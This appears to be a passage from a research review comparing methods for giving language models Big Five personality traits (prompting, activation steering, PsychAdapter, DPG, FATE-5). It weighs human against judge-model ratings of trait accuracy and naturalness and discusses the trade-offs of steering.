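To test the methods, the researchers had two copies of a model, each with its own random profile, talk to each other for ten turns. The researchers chose topics that should bring out a particular trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Evaluators picked the speaker who showed more of the trait, so guessing would give a trait accuracy of 50%. They also rated how human-like and fluent the dialogue was from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

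Three judge models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash) rated 100 dialogues per method. For Llama 3 8B, 59 people also rated ten of these dialogues per method, or 50 in total. They provided 984 evaluations, about twenty per dialogue.

| Method (Llama 3 8B) | Trait accuracy, people | Trait accuracy, judges | Naturalness, people | Naturalness, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 73.3 | 63.7 | 74.4 | 39.4 |
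| Steering | 78.5 | 77.3 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2 | 77.0 | 53.6 | 14.7 |
| DPG | 69.9 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 67.8 | 43.0 |

According to the human raters, FATE-5 matched steering's trait accuracy and was nearly as natural as prompting. On the original five-point scale, prompting scored about 4.0 for naturalness, FATE-5 about 3.7 and steering about 1.8. The gap between steering and the other two is too large to be due to chance in which dialogues the raters saw.

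The advantage in trait accuracy is much less certain. With ten dialogues per method, a single dialogue can change the figure by up to ten points, and FATE-5 leads prompting by only 5.4. Some dialogues were probably also very hard to judge, because two random scores between 0 and 100 differ by less than ten points 19% of the time.

A dialogue can also sound natural and still be a caricature. The study didn't compare its dialogues with conversations between real people or with dialogues from the same models without an assigned personality, so we can't tell how much prompting itself reduced naturalness.

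People rated every method as more natural than the judge models did. The averages cover different numbers of dialogues, but that seems unlikely to explain the 35-point gap for prompting. On the 50 dialogues that both groups rated, their naturalness scores correlated at 0.84, which the researchers take as support for using judges alone on the other two models. But the correlation doesn't reflect how much higher people's ratings were overall, and the very poor steering dialogues help to raise it.

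The judges also reversed people's order of the two best methods, rating FATE-5 as more natural than prompting. FATE-5 was the only method trained to score well with a judge model. The evaluation used different judges, but they may share some of Llama's biases. With ten dialogues per method, the difference could also be due to chance. On trait accuracy, the judges ranked prompting last of the five methods, while people ranked it third.

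A study without human raters would therefore have correctly found that steering damages the text, but it would have underrated prompting on both measures. Judge models seem adequate for detecting large differences between methods but unreliable for choosing between methods that perform similarly. Their absolute scores may mean little for naturalness in particular. In *PERSONA*, however, GPT-4.1-mini and three experts rated how strongly replies showed a trait, and their average ratings were almost identical (3.28 and 3.29 out of 5).

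The human ratings also have weaknesses. The raters were paid crowdworkers, who may have been lenient, and their agreement on naturalness was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45). Averaging about twenty ratings per dialogue makes the scores much more stable but would not remove any leniency the raters shared. Human opinion is still the relevant measure of whether people find a chatbot natural.

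For Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B, the only results are the judges' ratings. FATE-5 had the higher trait accuracy on both models. The judges rated prompting as more natural on Gemma (54.1 against 39.1) and FATE-5 as more natural on OLMo (45.4 against 39.8).

### What each part of FATE-5 contributes

The researchers also removed parts of FATE-5 on Llama 3 8B and had the judges rate the results:

| Version | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
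|---|---|---|
| Complete FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 |
| Without preference training | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| Without questionnaire training | 51.3 | 34.2 |
| Preference training on naturalness only (λ = 0) | 62.7 | 19.4 |
| More weight on the trait (λ = 2) | 78.7 | 32.5 |
| Plain numerical prompt | 69.0 | 46.2 |

The last row weakens the case against prompting. Its prompt gave each trait a score, a level and a short description, such as "Conscientiousness: 20/100 (very low)" followed by "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured". It scored better than the prompt in the main comparison on both measures and closed nearly half of the gap in trait accuracy. The judges also found it slightly more natural than FATE-5. Results for prompting therefore depend on the prompt used. People did not rate this one.

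Without questionnaire training, trait accuracy fell almost to chance, so the soft prompt seems to have learned very little about personality from the dialogues, even though many of them were comments by real people. PsychAdapter and DPG learned more from the same dialogues without questionnaires, so the dialogues did contain information about personality. In FATE-5, training on questionnaires produced a trait that people could recognise in conversation. *The Personality Illusion* found that a prompt could change self-reports without changing behaviour, but its tasks were less closely related to the trait than a chat about making friends is to extraversion.

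Training for naturalness alone made the dialogues less natural because tied scores left few pairs to train on. Llama rated naturalness on a five-point scale, so the five candidates for a profile often tied. The researchers had to discard those profiles, which left 37 usable pairs instead of 198. The resulting model's replies averaged about 12 tokens, a third of the usual length.

### The held-out questionnaires

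The researchers then gave the models two inventories not used in training, the BFI-2 and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI). They compared the models' trait scores with the requested ones for 25 random profiles. The table gives the typical error on the 0–100 scale. A model that always scored 50 would have an error of about 28.9.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
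| Prompting | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Steering | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 28.8 | 39.8 | 27.3 |
| DPG | 28.5 | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

FATE-5 was the most accurate. When the researchers raised one target score from 0 to 100 and kept the others at 50, FATE-5's inventory scores correlated with the target at 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.94 for prompting.

But FATE-5 was the only method with questionnaire training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better in general. The new inventories also resembled those used in training. The BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI, and "tends to be quiet" appears in both, so FATE-5 had been trained on at least one of the test items word for word. Even where the wording differs, all these inventories cover the same five traits in similar ways.

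The results show that FATE-5 learned more than a list of answers, because its scores followed the requested level in small steps and the test included conversational questions, whereas in training it only had to reply to each item with a single digit. On a five-point scale, rounding in the training answers would by itself produce a typical error of $25/\sqrt{12}\approx 7.2$, so errors of 9 to 12 are close to the best that this training could achieve. The test is good evidence that a user can set FATE-5's self-report precisely, but weak evidence of construct validity, because the model was trained to give the right answers and so its scores are no longer an independent check. Separate results for the TIPI, which is not a revision of either training inventory, would be more convincing.

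Steering had the opposite pattern. People and judges could usually tell from the conversation which steered speaker had more of a trait, but the steered models' inventory scores were hardly better than a constant 50, so an inventory alone would not have shown the difference.

### Whether steering has to sound unnatural

The steering in this comparison was harsher than *PERSONA*'s. *PERSONA* adds a direction at one layer, whereas the FATE-5 researchers added theirs throughout the middle half of the network, which is 16 layers in Llama 3 8B, and added five at once. If the five directions have equal length and are at right angles, a profile extreme on all five traits moves the state $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as far as a profile extreme on one. Overlapping directions could move it even further. *PERSONA* describes its directions as approximately independent, but *Activation Steering with Jungian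 Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites later work that found that the Big Five directions depend on one another.

The researchers tried several steering strengths, excluded those that produced broken text and kept the one that best predicted held-out dialogues. But results at one strength can't show how much naturalness the text loses as trait expression increases. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. It searches for the strength at which each steering method's text reaches the same level of coherence, then compares how strongly the trait comes through.

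Too much steering strength is harmful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as strength increases, trait expression peaks at moderate levels and then declines, while coherence and relevance fall throughout. Personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier than features of style or formatting. The choice of layer matters because steering at a well-chosen layer requires less strength. At the same strength, *PERSONA*'s average trait score in Qwen2.5 7B was 71.4 at layer 20 and no higher than 57 at the four other layers tested. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) selects the layer separately for each trait and prompt.

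Steered text can remain coherent with good settings. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 71 to 78 for compassion and about 87 to 95 for coherence at the best layers. At high strengths, one of the three steering methods severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30 of 80.

Compassion is an easy case, however, because chatbots are compassionate by default. *Steering at the Source* found that coherence collapsed sooner when steering amplified unusual characters, such as an evil or a chronically helpless one, than when it suppressed them. A simulated anxious pupil may therefore lose more naturalness than a simulated kind tutor. The usual benchmarks don't detect this incoherence. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six characters, even at strengths where the text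 had become incoherent. *PERSONA*'s stable MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that its steered text stayed coherent, especially since its automatic controller had set the strength close to zero for those questions.

*Steering at the Source* suggests that the damage comes from where the direction is added. The usual place is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer contributes, so a change there also disturbs information unrelated to the character. The paper instead steers three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, and produces the characters with much less damage. Its experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B but did not test the Big Five.

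So better settings would probably raise steering's human rating of 20.2. It is unclear how far they could raise it without losing the trait, because these studies used judge models to measure coherence and none asked people whether the dialogue seemed natural.

Gentle steering may also be too weak to notice. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found directions for Llama 3.3 70B by having it play 406 fictional characters and relating its internal states to the characters' Big Five scores. At strengths that kept the text coherent, steering changed which statements about extraversion the model chose to describe itself. It had little visible effect on open-ended answers, though the researchers only inspected these informally. When the prompt described an extravert, steering didn't affect even the choice of statements. They steered only the last token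 of the input, which may have had a weaker effect than steering every token of the reply.

### Who can use these methods

Steering, soft prompts and adapters require access to a model's internal states, embeddings or weights. People who use a closed model through a chat window or standard API, such as researchers simulating survey respondents, usually don't have that access, so they have to rely on prompts or whatever fine-tuning the company offers. The company itself could build these controls into its product.

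The FATE-5 comparison used three small open models from 2024, with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Serapio-García and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models followed trait prompts better, at least on questionnaires, so prompting alone might work better on a current large model. Nobody has yet repeated the human comparison on one.
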